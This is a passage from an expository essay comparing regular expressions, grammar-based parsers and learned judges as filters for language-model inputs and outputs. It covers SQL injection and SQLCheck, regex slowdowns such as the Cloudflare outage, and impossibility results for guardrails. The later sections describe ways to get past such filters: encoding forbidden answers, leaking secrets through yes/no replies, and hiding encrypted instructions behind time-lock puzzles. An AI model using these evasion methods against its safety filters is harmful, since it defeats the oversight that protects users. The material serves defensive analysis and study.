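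Two parsers can also accept the same texts but read them differently. Given `8 - 3 - 2`, one may work from the left and get 3, while the other works from the right and gets 7. To find such cases, Sassaman and colleagues compare the structures that two parsers build from the same input. Each difference may be a flaw, but finding none does not prove that the parsers agree.

### SQL injection

The best precedent for filters with grammars comes from databases. Web applications often build a database query by inserting a user's input into fixed text. In an SQL injection, the input contains pieces of SQL, the query language, so the finished query does something the programmer never intended.

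Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, give the example of an online shop that looks up a customer's stored credit cards. Each type of card has a number. When John asks for his cards of type 2, the shop sends this query:

`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2`

If somebody enters `2 OR 1=1` as the card type, the condition at the end changes to this:

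`uname='John' AND cardtype=2 OR 1=1`

SQL groups AND before OR, much as arithmetic groups multiplication before addition. A parser that reads the condition builds a parse tree, which shows what belongs to what:

```
OR
├── AND
│   ├── uname = 'John'
│   └── cardtype = 2
└── 1 = 1
```

The right-hand branch is always true, so the database returns every card number in the table. The shop's program makes quotation marks in the input harmless, but this input has none.

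In the legitimate query, the input "2" is a complete branch of the tree, a number. In the other query, the "2" is inside the AND branch and "1=1" is its own branch, so no single branch contains exactly the input. Su and Wassermann therefore define an attack as a query that parses but contains some piece of user input that is not a complete branch of a kind the programmer allows. The definition requires the query to parse because a query with a syntax error will not run.

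Their program, SQLCheck, puts a marker before and after each input as it enters the application, and the markers travel with the input into the query:

`uname='⟨John⟩' AND cardtype=⟨2 OR 1=1⟩`

SQLCheck then parses the query with a version of the SQL grammar that has extra rules for the markers. In simplified form, one of them is:

`<number> ::= <digits> | "⟨" <digits> "⟩"`

After "⟨2", the rule allows only more digits or the closing marker. The parser finds OR instead, so the parse fails and SQLCheck blocks the query. If the input is just "2", the parse succeeds, and SQLCheck removes the markers and sends the query to the database.

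Reading the input as the receiver does is more precise than searching it for dangerous strings. The words "DROP TABLE employee" can be a command to delete a table or harmless text inside quotation marks, so no pattern applied to the input alone can classify them correctly. A filter that bans the single quote would also reject the customer name O'Brian.

Su and Wassermann tested SQLCheck on five real web applications, including a bookstore and a staff directory, each in two programming languages. The inputs came from another research group, which had collected known attacks from public security advisories and confirmed that they worked on the unprotected applications. For each language, the test used 18,424 attacks and 3,824 legitimate queries. SQLCheck blocked every attack and passed every legitimate query, taking about 3 milliseconds per query.

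Su and Wassermann had already proved the method correct under their definition, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program does what the proof assumes. Nobody had written the attacks specifically to defeat SQLCheck. Su and Wassermann point out that such an attacker could find the markers, which were random four-letter strings, by trying them all, and they describe a fix. Their definition assumes that the fixed part of each query can be trusted, so it does not cover a programmer's own mistakes.

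Robert Hansen and Meredith Patterson presented a related method in 2005. Their tool, Dejector, starts from a list of queries that the application is supposed to send. It reduces the SQL grammar to the rules those queries use and rejects any query that does not fit the reduced grammar. Dejector therefore checks the whole query and needs no markers.

The two tools also differ in where their grammar comes from. Dejector takes its grammar from PostgreSQL's source code, so the filter and the database read queries the same way. However, a new version of the database's parser may require a new version of the filter. Su and Wassermann considered building their check into the database but decided against it because, they argued, applications often move from one database to another and the protection could disappear without the programmer noticing.

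A filter with a separate grammar may again read its input differently from the receiver. Sassaman and colleagues list several later tools that parse a different version of SQL from the one used by the database they protect, and none came with a proof that the two versions are equivalent. They also cite a flaw in PostgreSQL's handling of text encodings. A filter that treated each byte as one character would accept certain strings in which the database read several bytes as one character and ended the quoted text early.

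How much of this success is due to context-free matching? In the card example, not much. The regex `^[0-9]+$`, applied to the card type alone, would have blocked the attack. The programmer would need a suitable regex for every field, however, and no strict regex will do for a field that may contain arithmetic with nested brackets. (SQLCheck's tests allowed arithmetic expressions as input.)

Some later tools describe the legitimate queries with a finite automaton. Gary Wassermann and others defended this approximation because they had not found application code that builds nested queries recursively. Sassaman and colleagues replied that PostgreSQL's grammar contains four rules with this kind of nesting. Both may be right, since the first claim seems to be about the queries that applications build and the second about the queries that the database accepts. An attacker can use anything the database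 accepts, which favors the second view. But Sassaman and colleagues grant that the finite-state tools did well on existing collections of attacks, and they give no figures for attacks that nesting would let through.

### A validator for web messages

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, also has a published grammar. In *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols*, Ganty, Köpf and Valero (2016) built a program that checks HTTP messages using only context-free grammars and regexes.

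Other researchers had argued that context-free grammars were too weak for this, mainly because of length fields. For example, an HTTP message may include `Content-Length: 47` before a body of 47 characters. Ganty and colleagues prove that if the number can be arbitrarily large, no context-free grammar can check it, and neither can any finite set of context-free grammars that must all match. But real programs limit the number, so even a finite automaton can do the check in principle, although it needs a separate state for each possible length, or ten billion states for a ten-digit number.

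A grammar can be far smaller, because each rule can double the length covered by the one before. If F0 stands for any one character, F1 for two F0's, F2 for two F1's, and so on, then F10 stands for 1,024 characters. When the message gives its length in binary, each digit 1 adds the corresponding F to the body. For example, 101 is five in binary, so it adds F2 (four characters) and F0 (one character). To check lengths of up to thirty binary digits, or about a billion characters, the grammar needs only 92 rules plus one for each character in the alphabet.

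Ganty and colleagues cite a proof that any single context-free grammar for checking that two strings of limited length are equal grows exponentially with the length. They instead use many small grammars, one for each position in the string, and accept the message only if all of them match.

The finished validator has a main grammar of 1,013 rules, another 871 rules for length fields, three small grammars for comparing version numbers, and 260 regexes for 91 further requirements, so even this validator relies heavily on regexes. On 239 test messages, it agreed with HTTPolice, an established hand-written checker, on all but two. HTTPolice rejected those two for errors in their JSON or XML content, which the validator did not check. The validator took 16 seconds for the whole set and HTTPolice took 60, but the comparison is a little unfair because HTTPolice runs in Python and the validator is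 compiled code.

Few developers have taken up such methods. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, LangSec had not been widely adopted, and that nobody had studied whether its tools are easy to use.

### Code that a model writes

Language models often output program code, which has a grammar, so an output filter can parse it. Guardrail systems for AI agents have begun to check code. Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, which *AgentWall* (2026) cites among earlier work on agent safety, has a component for this called CodeShield.

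The best public evidence on how well syntax-aware rules find insecure code comes from tests of Semgrep, a widely used scanner. Semgrep parses code and compares its structure with patterns, so it ignores differences in spacing and layout that can stop a regex from matching. The tests did not include CodeShield, which may do better or worse.

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran Semgrep on about 20,000 pieces of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects. Half contained a known vulnerability, and the other half were versions in which the developers had fixed one. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. Ranking the cases by number of warnings distinguished the two groups no better than chance.

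A single rule produced 63% of the warnings that counted. It matches every call to `memset`, a function that fills a block of memory with one value, whether or not the memory holds anything sensitive. Semgrep's logs also showed parsing problems or timeouts in 79% of the cases, although Semgrep reported every run as a success.

The test is harsh because a fix often changes only a few lines, and any warning elsewhere in the changed files counts against the scanner, even if it points to a different real flaw. But CodeQL and Infer, two scanners that analyze code more deeply, did hardly better on the same test. Tang and colleagues examined the cases with the largest drops in score and found that the genuine misses occurred either because the rules did not describe the defect or because the code was never analyzed. More powerful matching would not help with missing rules, because someone still has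 to work out what the defect looks like and write a rule for it.

Semgrep also missed most flaws in two smaller studies from 2026. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested it on 26 small Python applications deliberately made insecure for teaching and competitions. Semgrep found 17.5% of the 676 vulnerabilities, and only 20.5% of its warnings were correct. Pellew and Raza sell a competing scanner, but they published their data and scoring code so others can check the result.

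In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested Semgrep and language models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. Semgrep with public rules found none of the flaws. The best language model found the known flaw in 63% of its attempts. Four flaws is a very small sample, and Neef and colleagues note that better rules might have caught more.

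One of the four flaws was missed by every model. The plugin made the user's text safe, then rewrote it with a regex that made it unsafe again. The models that examined this code saw the first step and concluded that the code was safe. The same kind of problem occurs when a filter deletes "cat" from "cacatt", because the edit comes after the check and leaves a new "cat".

These results are compatible with the SQL case. SQLCheck enforces a structural rule, that the input must be one complete branch of the parse tree, and the tree contains everything needed to apply it. Whether code is insecure usually depends on what the code will do. A parse tree helps a programmer write a rule about that behavior but does not supply the rule.

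### A receiver without a grammar

SQL has an exact grammar, and a database rejects anything that does not fit it. A language model accepts any text, including misspelled sentences, half-finished code and mixtures of languages. In formal language theory, the language it accepts is the set of all strings, which a one-state finite automaton can recognize. A filter that recognizes exactly this language lets everything through, so it is useless.

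A language model accepts any text, so the LangSec requirement has to apply to how the model interprets it. Nobody has a grammar for that. If the model can interpret Base64, a rhyme or a hint, a filter that reads as the model does must be able to interpret them too. For free text, this argument favors a second model as the filter over a grammar.

A developer can mark which part of a prompt is the user's text and which part comes from a fetched document, much as SQLCheck marks the input in a query. But SQLCheck works because the database's grammar gives the markers a fixed meaning, so an input that is a single number can't change the rest of the query. A language model isn't bound by any such rule, and it may follow an instruction inside the marked text however carefully the developer has marked it.

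The analogy works much better for a model's output. When a model writes a database query or fills in a form for another program, the receiver is an ordinary parser, and the developer can give the filter the same grammar. The developer can also follow the first LangSec principle and simplify the format, or use a grammar to restrict what the model can generate. But a grammar constrains only the form of the output. A query can be well formed, match an approved structure and still request the wrong customer's records.

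One answer from a model may also pass through several receivers. Suppose the assistant on the crossword site sends its reply as JSON, and the site extracts the text, removes the notes in brackets and inserts the rest into a web page. The JSON parser, the note remover and the browser each follow their own rules, and a filter that checks the original reply has to account for all of them. Searching for "umbrella" is easier after the site has removed the notes, because there are no brackets left to pair and an ordinary regex is enough.

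## The case for regular expressions: limited depth, simple search and speed

A filter that bans a phrase everywhere, like the one for "umbrella" in the first section, can ignore brackets. An automaton needs only nine states to find that word, one for each number of letters matched so far, from zero to eight. More generally, if a finite automaton can recognize a pattern, another can recognize every text that contains it. Recursion adds nothing to such a search because it already finds every occurrence.

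A lot of security software relies on regexes. *Is Reuse All You Need?* (Çakar, Burmane and colleagues, 2025) includes web firewalls, the intrusion detector Snort and the antivirus program ClamAV among its examples. Some rules depend on nesting, but even for those the case for regexes is better than the theory in the first section suggests.

### Nesting of limited depth

The proof that no finite automaton can track nesting assumes that the nesting depth is unlimited. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies bracket languages with limited depth. A text belongs to such a language if its brackets, which come in *k* kinds, nest properly and no more than *d* are open at any point.

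A finite automaton can recognize this language with one state for each possible list of open brackets. There is one empty list, there are *k* lists with one bracket, *k*<sup>2</sup> lists with two, and so on. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + ... + *k*<sup>*d*</sup>

These are the live states, from which the text can still be properly nested. One more state is for texts that already contain an error. No smaller automaton works, because each list of open brackets requires a different sequence of closing brackets.

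| Depth limit | One kind of bracket | Two kinds | Three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 121 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,047 | 88,573 |
| 20 | 21 | 2,097,151 | 5,230,176,601 |

A computer can easily store an automaton with 88,573 states. Its table needs seven entries per state, one for each of the six bracket characters and one for all other characters, which comes to about 2.5 megabytes. With twenty levels of nesting and three kinds of bracket, the table would no longer fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

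So a finite automaton can handle ten levels of three kinds of bracket. That does not make it a good way to write the rule down. A person can't check 88,573 states by reading them, whereas the grammar takes one line and has no depth limit:

`<nest> ::= "" | "(" <nest> ")" <nest> | "[" <nest> "]" <nest> | "{" <nest> "}" <nest>`

A program can generate the automaton from this grammar and a depth limit. But people then write and audit the grammar, and the automaton is only a way to run it.

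Regexes have the same problem, depending on the number of kinds. The regex `\([^()]*\)` matches a note in round brackets with no brackets inside it. Putting this pattern inside a similar one allows another level:

`\((?:[^()]|\([^()]*\))*\)`

Each further level adds 15 characters, so a regex for ten levels has 145, which is clumsy but usable, compared with 19 for the recursive PCRE pattern in the second section. With three kinds of bracket, however, each level must contain three copies of the level below it, and a regex built this way for ten levels has about 1.6 million characters. AWS limits a customer's regex to 500 characters, which is enough for 33 levels of round brackets but only two levels with three kinds of bracket.

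A better option is a stack that holds at most ten brackets. It has the same 88,573 possible contents, so in theory it is the same finite automaton, but a programmer can write it in a few lines. Hewitt and colleagues use this idea to show that a neural network with only 150 hidden units can generate a language with 100,000 kinds of bracket and a depth limit of three. The automaton for that language needs more than 10<sup>15</sup> states, but the network can be small because it stores the list of open brackets in a compact code.

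A filter with a depth limit also needs a rule for texts that go deeper. If it blocks them, a sender can't evade it by adding layers beyond the limit, but it will also block harmless texts that go that deep. Such false positives should be rare in ordinary prose. Hewitt and colleagues cite studies in which clauses inside other clauses seldom went more than three deep. Program code and data files can go deeper, so the limit has to suit the format.

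### Patterns that match too much on purpose

A blocking filter does not have to match its target exactly. If its pattern matches everything in the target and some other texts, its only errors are false positives. A developer can therefore replace a context-free target with a regular language that contains it.

There are general methods for finding one. Mehryar Mohri and Mark-Jan Nederhof described a simple one in 2001, which cuts each rule of the grammar at its self-reference. Suppose the crossword site wants to block replies that consist of the answer in any number of pairs of brackets:

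`<wrapped> ::= "umbrella" | "(" <wrapped> ")"`

The method splits off whatever follows the self-reference and gives it a symbol of its own:

```
<wrapped> ::= "umbrella" <after> | "(" <wrapped>
<after>   ::= "" | ")" <after>
```

Every self-reference now comes at the end of its alternative, so the grammar expresses only repetition, and the regex `^\(*umbrella\)*$` describes the same language. The new grammar no longer requires the numbers of opening and closing brackets to match, so the filter will also block "((umbrella)", which matters little here.

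*A Complete Refinement Procedure for Regular Separability of Context-Free Languages* (2014) describes a procedure of this kind, due to Nederhof, that always produces a pattern matching every string in the original language. A blocking filter needs that guarantee, but the pattern can also match many other strings, sometimes all of them. For the one-line grammar for three kinds of bracket, the procedure produces a pattern that matches every string of brackets, including ")(", so a filter that blocked every match would be useless.

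Nederhof's *Practical Experiments with Regular Approximation of Context-free Languages* explains why regular approximations lose precision. A parser that enters a rule must later return to the place it came from. The basic approximation doesn't record that place, so it may continue at any place that mentions the rule. Nederhof's refined version stores the most recent few places and discards the oldest when the list gets too long. A longer list makes the approximation more precise but the automaton larger.

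Only self-embedding rules need approximation. These let a symbol expand into a string that contains the same symbol with other symbols on both sides. For a grammar without such rules, Nederhof gives an algorithm that builds a finite automaton accepting exactly the same strings.

Adding a single counter to the automaton also preserves more precision. According to *Language Approximation With One-Counter Automata* (2017), approximations with a counter are generally more precise than those with a finite automaton alone. If there is only one kind of bracket, no approximation is needed because a counter can track the nesting exactly.

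For many filters, the depth limit already gives a good approximation. A filter that is exact down to ten levels and blocks anything deeper covers the whole target, and its only false positives are innocent texts with more than ten levels. (If a filter passes only texts that match, the approximation has to err the other way, and match too little. Nederhof covers methods for that too.)

### Linear and cubic parsing

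A deterministic finite automaton reads a text of 100,000 characters, or about 17,000 words of English, in 100,000 steps, whatever the pattern. Çakar and colleagues note that such an automaton can be exponentially larger than a nondeterministic one for the same pattern, which may be in several states at once. The nondeterministic version uses less memory but needs more computation for each character.

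Using a stack does not have to make matching slower. A parser for a deterministic grammar runs in time proportional to the length of the text. Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams (2015) point out in *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser* that a single pass is enough to check nested brackets. A filter for JSON or SQL therefore loses little speed by following the nesting.

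Parsing takes a lot of computation when the algorithm must handle any context-free grammar. The CYK algorithm of the 1960s fills in a table that lists, for every stretch of the text, which symbols of the grammar can produce it. To fill in one entry, it tries every way to cut the stretch in two and looks up both parts. A text of *n* characters has about *n*<sup>2</sup>/2 stretches, each with up to *n* places to cut, so the work grows with *n*<sup>3</sup>. Earley's algorithm of 1970 has the same *n*<sup>3</sup> growth in the worst case but is faster for some grammars.

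The next table leaves out constant factors, such as the size of the grammar, and assumes a billion steps per second.

| Method | Growth | Steps for 100,000 characters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automaton | *n* | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Stack parser, deterministic grammar | *n* | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Earley, unambiguous grammar | *n*<sup>2</sup> | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
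| CYK or Earley, any grammar | *n*<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 12 days |

If the grammar needs cubic time, a general parser is too slow for long texts, since it would take an estimated twelve days to parse about 100,000 characters. By the same estimate, a message of 1,000 characters would take one second.

### What the results of 2026 changed

Advances in mathematics in 2026 have changed the known limits on general parsing. In 1975 Leslie Valiant showed how to fill in the CYK table by multiplying matrices of zeros and ones. A parser can therefore run in about *n*<sup>ω</sup> steps, where ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is the smallest power of *n* needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices. In March 2026, *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* gave 2.371552 as the best known upper limit on ω.

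OpenAI lowered that limit to 9/4 in October. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that on November 24 the company released a preprint whose main theorem is that ω is exactly 9/4. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm for integer matrices with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4. The algorithm works for Valiant's purpose because a program can multiply zeros and ones as integers and then treat every non-zero result as a one. For 100,000 characters, the estimate falls from about 720 billion steps to about 180 billion.

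This will not make any filter run faster. Abboud and colleagues write that Valiant's method has had little success in practice because the theoretically fastest ways to multiply matrices are impractical and simpler parsers often outperform it. Maier also expects no change to practical computing.

It is less clear than it was whether another parser could be faster than Valiant's. Lee's earlier paper, *Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication*, seemed to set a limit, but Abboud and colleagues point out that its result matters only when the grammar is far larger than the text. They constructed a small, fixed grammar for which any parser faster than Valiant's would also give a faster way to find *k*-cliques, which are groups of *k* points in a network that all connect to one another. Nobody had found a faster way to do that in decades, which was the evidence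 that Valiant's method was the best possible.

Several assumptions of this kind have since turned out to be false. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) refutes one about cliques in more general networks, almost entirely with the help of AI, and lists others that were refuted within weeks. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a paper whose title describes the *k*-clique hypothesis as "dead, for good". If that hypothesis is false, the argument of Abboud and colleagues is no longer a reason to think Valiant's method is optimal. This wouldn't imply that a faster parser exists, because their construction turns a fast parser into a fast clique finder, not the reverse.

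*Average-Case Parsing of Unambiguous Context-Free Grammars* (Inaba, 2026) gives a parser for unambiguous grammars, in which each text has at most one parse tree. The parser needs about *n*<sup>1.5</sup> steps on average for a text of *n* characters, or some 32 million for 100,000 characters. The worst case is still *n*<sup>2</sup>. Inaba knows of no unambiguous grammar that lacks a linear-time parser, but whether all of them have one is an open question.

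For a filter, the worst case matters more than Inaba's average over random strings, because the sender of a message can choose the text that takes longest. Deterministic grammars avoid this problem because they can be parsed in a fixed number of steps per character. The 2026 results don't change that bound, since no parser that has to read the whole text can do better.

### Runaway backtracking

All these figures are for algorithms that avoid repeating work. Perl, PCRE and Python instead match regexes by backtracking, as SNOBOL4 does, which can mean reading the same characters many times.

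The pattern `\((?:[^()]+)*\)` is a small example. It matches an opening bracket, any number of groups of other characters, and a closing bracket. The mistake is the plus sign, which lets a group have more than one character, so the engine can divide the same text into groups in many ways. It can match "abc" as one group, as "ab" and "c", as "a" and "bc", or as three single letters.

If the text is "(abc", with no closing bracket, an engine without special safeguards tries all four ways of dividing the letters and fails each time at the missing bracket. It also tries stopping after "ab", after "a" and before any letter. That makes eight attempts, and each further letter doubles the number, so thirty letters require more than a billion.

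Adding recursion does not help:

`\((?:[^()]+|(?R))*\)`

This pattern can match nested notes, but it divides "abc" in the same four ways and takes just as long to fail. Removing the plus sign gives the recursive pattern from the second section, which can divide the letters in only one way. PCRE also accepts `++` in place of `+`, which stops the engine from giving back characters it has matched. A careful author can therefore avoid this slowdown, whether or not the pattern is recursive.

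MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses lists slow regexes as CWE-1333. One of the best-documented cases is an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's John Graham-Cumming wrote the company's account, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

At 13:42 UTC that day, an engineer released a new rule for the company's web firewall, a filter that checks incoming requests for attacks. The first alarm went off three minutes later. The rule's regex was using up the processors that handled web traffic across Cloudflare's worldwide network, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that 80% of the traffic was gone. The team shut down the firewall everywhere at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09. Cloudflare turned the firewall back on at 14:52, after finding the cause and putting a fix in place.

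The trouble came from a part of the regex that amounts to `.*.*=.*`, or "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". Graham-Cumming counted the steps that a backtracking engine takes:

| Text | Steps |
|---|---|
| `x=x` | 23 |
| `x=` followed by 20 x's | 555 |
| 20 x's with no equals sign | 4,067 |

This growth is much slower than doubling with every letter, but it was enough to stop the service. The rule was on trial and could not block requests, but the firewall still had to run its regex on every one. Cloudflare's tests had checked which requests the rules caught, but not how much processor time the rules used. Weeks earlier, a change meant to make the firewall faster had accidentally removed a safeguard against slow regexes. The firewall used PCRE, which supports recursion, but this regex did not use it.

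Cloudflare inspected all 3,868 of its firewall rules and decided to switch to RE2 or to the regex engine of the programming language Rust, both of which have guaranteed limits on their running time. Both engines build on a method that Ken Thompson published in 1968. The program reads each character once and keeps track of every state the automaton could be in, instead of trying one alternative and coming back for the next. On `x=x`, the first "x" could belong to either of the first two "anything" parts, so the program stores both possibilities and reads on. At the equals sign it adds the third part as a possibility, and the pattern has matched.

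Recursive patterns can't use this method as it stands, because each possibility would need its own stack and the number of different stacks can grow exponentially. The CYK table avoids this problem by storing results for stretches of text, which is why it takes cubic instead of linear time. A developer who wants both recursion and guaranteed linear time needs a deterministic grammar and a parser made for it.

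A plain regex can also be slow. Python's standard regex module backtracks, so a badly written pattern can slow the regex rail in NeMo Guardrails, just as one slowed Cloudflare's firewall. Customers' patterns in Model Armor avoid this problem because they follow RE2's rules.

### When a phrase's position matters

Some rules do depend on the structure of the text. A news site might let its assistant quote an insult from a politician's speech but not insult anyone itself. A search for the insult matches in both cases, so the filter has to track where each quotation begins and ends. If the site uses straight quotation marks, which look the same at both ends, the filter needs only two states, inside and outside a quotation. If quotations can be nested, with different opening and closing marks, the filter has to count how many are open.

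The crossword site's rule about notes to the editor is of the same kind, but if the site deletes the notes, the reply "umb(see 4 down)rella" reaches the player as "umbrella". The filter therefore has to store how many letters of the word it has matched while it skips a note. It needs eight values for the letters matched, from zero to seven, and eleven for the depth, from zero to ten. That makes 88 combinations, plus one state for "block", or 89 states in total, as long as the filter also blocks anything deeper than ten levels.

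Those 89 states still form a finite automaton, so a filter that checks structure does not necessarily need recursion. But if notes can use three kinds of bracket that have to match, the automaton needs 708,585 states, and it has to change whenever the site adds a kind of bracket or bans a longer word. At that point a small stack is easier to write and check, and it is no slower.

With data formats, the case for a parser is stronger still. Suppose the assistant replies in JSON, and the player sees only the outermost "answer" field:

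`{"notes": {"answer": "umbrella"}, "answer": "Try again"}`

A regex that looks for "umbrella" in an "answer" field can block a reply that would have shown the player only "Try again". A JSON parser finds the right field in linear time, and an ordinary regex can then search that field.

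## The case for learned judges: harm lies in meaning, not form

A JSON parser and a regex can together find the word "umbrella" in the right field of a reply, but they miss a description such as "the folding thing that people hold over their heads in the rain". Adding that phrase to the pattern list won't catch the next hint, which will use other words. A grammar that covered all such hints would have to describe every way an English sentence can hint at an umbrella, and recursion doesn't help a developer write it.

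Some texts have a forbidden meaning only because of what came before them. "Yes" is a harmless reply to most questions, but it is a clue if the player has just asked whether today's answer starts with U.

People who think that harm lies mostly in meaning therefore prefer a learned judge, which is a trained classifier or a language model that rates whether a text breaks a policy. The title of United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* sums up the idea. Some of the support for it comes from experiments and some from computability theory. The computability results are easy to overinterpret because they also count against learned judges.

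### When an exact filter exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when an output filter can be perfect. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a filter is a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each text. The filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden text that the model can produce and passes every permitted one. Meeting just one of these conditions is easy, since a filter can block everything or pass everything.

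A policy is decidable if some program can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If a program decides the policy, that program is the filter. The other direction takes a little more work, because a filter may look at the prompt as well as the answer, and its verdict could depend on both:

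1. Suppose that an exact filter exists, and that we want to know whether the policy forbids some text *w*.
2. Run the model on one prompt after another, with one set of random choices after another, until it produces *w*. The model can produce every text, so this search ends.
3. Give the filter *w* together with the prompt that led to it. The filter is exact, so it blocks *w* if the policy forbids it and passes it otherwise. Its verdict answers our question.

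The search would be absurdly slow, but the theorem concerns only whether a program exists.

If the policy is undecidable, every filter gets infinitely many texts wrong. A list of corrections could fix a filter with only finitely many mistakes, and the corrected program would decide the policy. For the same reason, a filter that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

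### Which policies a program can decide

Nested brackets, which defeat every finite automaton, are on the easy side of this line.

| What the policy forbids | Can a program decide it? |
|---|---|
| Texts that contain a banned phrase, from a list or a regex | Yes, with a finite automaton |
| Texts whose brackets do not nest properly | Yes, with a stack |
| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes |
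| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that send an email within their first 1,000 steps | Yes, by running them for 1,000 steps |
| Programs that ever send an email | No |

The last row follows from the halting problem. Take any program, and write a new one that runs the old one silently and sends an email if the old one stops. The new program sends an email exactly when the old one stops, so a filter that always recognized email-senders would solve the halting problem. The same argument covers any policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, unless it forbids all programs or none. This is a version of a theorem Henry Rice proved in 1953. The argument assumes that the model can write any program. If every program the model writes is sure to stop within a number of steps that we can compute from its text, a filter can run it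 and check what it does.

All regular and context-free languages are decidable. Replacing regexes with recursive patterns therefore lets a filter exactly enforce some additional decidable policies, such as one about nesting of unlimited depth, but no undecidable ones. No program can exactly enforce an undecidable policy, so the filter will make infinitely many mistakes whether it uses regexes or recursive patterns.

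A learned judge is also a program, so the same theorem applies to it. Amer and colleagues prove that even a filter that makes random choices will be wrong at least half the time on some text. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer learned judges to patterns, and the useful comparison is how often each is wrong in practice.

### Bounded length and average error

The theorem doesn't apply to real models, because they stop at some maximum length. Only finitely many texts fit within a given length, so an exact filter exists, even if it is just an enormous list. But for an undecidable policy, no single procedure can produce the right filter for every length limit. This differs from the depth limits in the previous section, where a program can build the automaton for any depth we choose. Amer and colleagues do not claim that the filter for a particular limit is impossible to obtain, or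 even that it requires large computing resources.

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. Some finite set of answers covers 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A filter that passes only the permitted answers in this set never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks at most one answer in a thousand. Such a filter exists for every policy, although nobody may know how to write it.

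A low average error rate is less reassuring when people look for the filter's mistakes on purpose. Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in ten gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and each success does $10 million of damage. The average damage is then $10 per use, however accurate the filter is on all other uses.

### When the recipient can decode a permitted text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give an impossibility result that does hold for texts of limited length. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on certain words, from semantic rules, such as a ban on explaining how to commit a crime. A semantic rule should treat an encoded text like the original if the recipient can decode it, because the recipient ends up with the same information.

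Suppose the model can apply any encoding a user describes, and the filter checks only the answer and has no information about what the user can decode. Say the policy permits "Tuesday" and forbids "umbrella". Some encoding swaps the two, and the user may have asked for it, so the filter has to forbid "Tuesday" as well. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the policy must forbid either everything or nothing.

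A system allowed to answer only yes or no can still pass on a secret. Five such answers can distinguish 32 possibilities, enough to identify any letter of the alphabet, so forty can spell out the eight-letter word "umbrella".

This result is compatible with the one about bounded length, because Amer and colleagues assume a fixed set of forbidden texts, while here the set depends on what the recipient can decode. But both of Glukhov's main assumptions are open to doubt. The first is that the model can work through any encoding without trouble. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, on graduate-level science questions. The model got 74.2% right in plain text, but only 49% and 32.3% under two methods that scattered the question and disguised the answer. Newer models may lose less accuracy, and Glukhov and colleagues expected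 tools such as code interpreters to narrow the gap.

The other assumption is that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues grant that their strict result doesn't cover a filter that also reads the prompt, where the user may have had to describe the encoding. They still think it is a mistake to rely on a language model to detect forbidden meanings, and would put more effort into controlling who and what can access each part of a system.

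### When an exact filter would take too long

An exact filter is of little use if it needs more computing time than anyone can provide. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this can happen. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time for everyone except the person who set it.

The classic puzzle is to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder on division by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. For a small example, suppose *n* is 77, the starting number is 2 and it is squared ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 times 11 and can use a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers,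 so 1,024 can be replaced by its own remainder on division by 60, which is 4, and 2<sup>4</sup> is 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a shortcut that works without them. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues show how to hide an encrypted instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt, along with a puzzle whose solution is the key. They encode both in the random choices that go into writing the prompt. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and reads the instruction, but a filter with much less time can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

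The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide things in, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, because a filter as capable as the model would take about as much computation to run and would itself need checking. The proof is weakest in what it requires of the model, which has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this construction is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, as in 2016, when thieves used one to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

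They prove a similar result for output filters, even those that run longer than the model. The result assumes that neither the filter nor the model has access to the true measure of harm, and the proof uses a definition of harm that is as artificial as the model.

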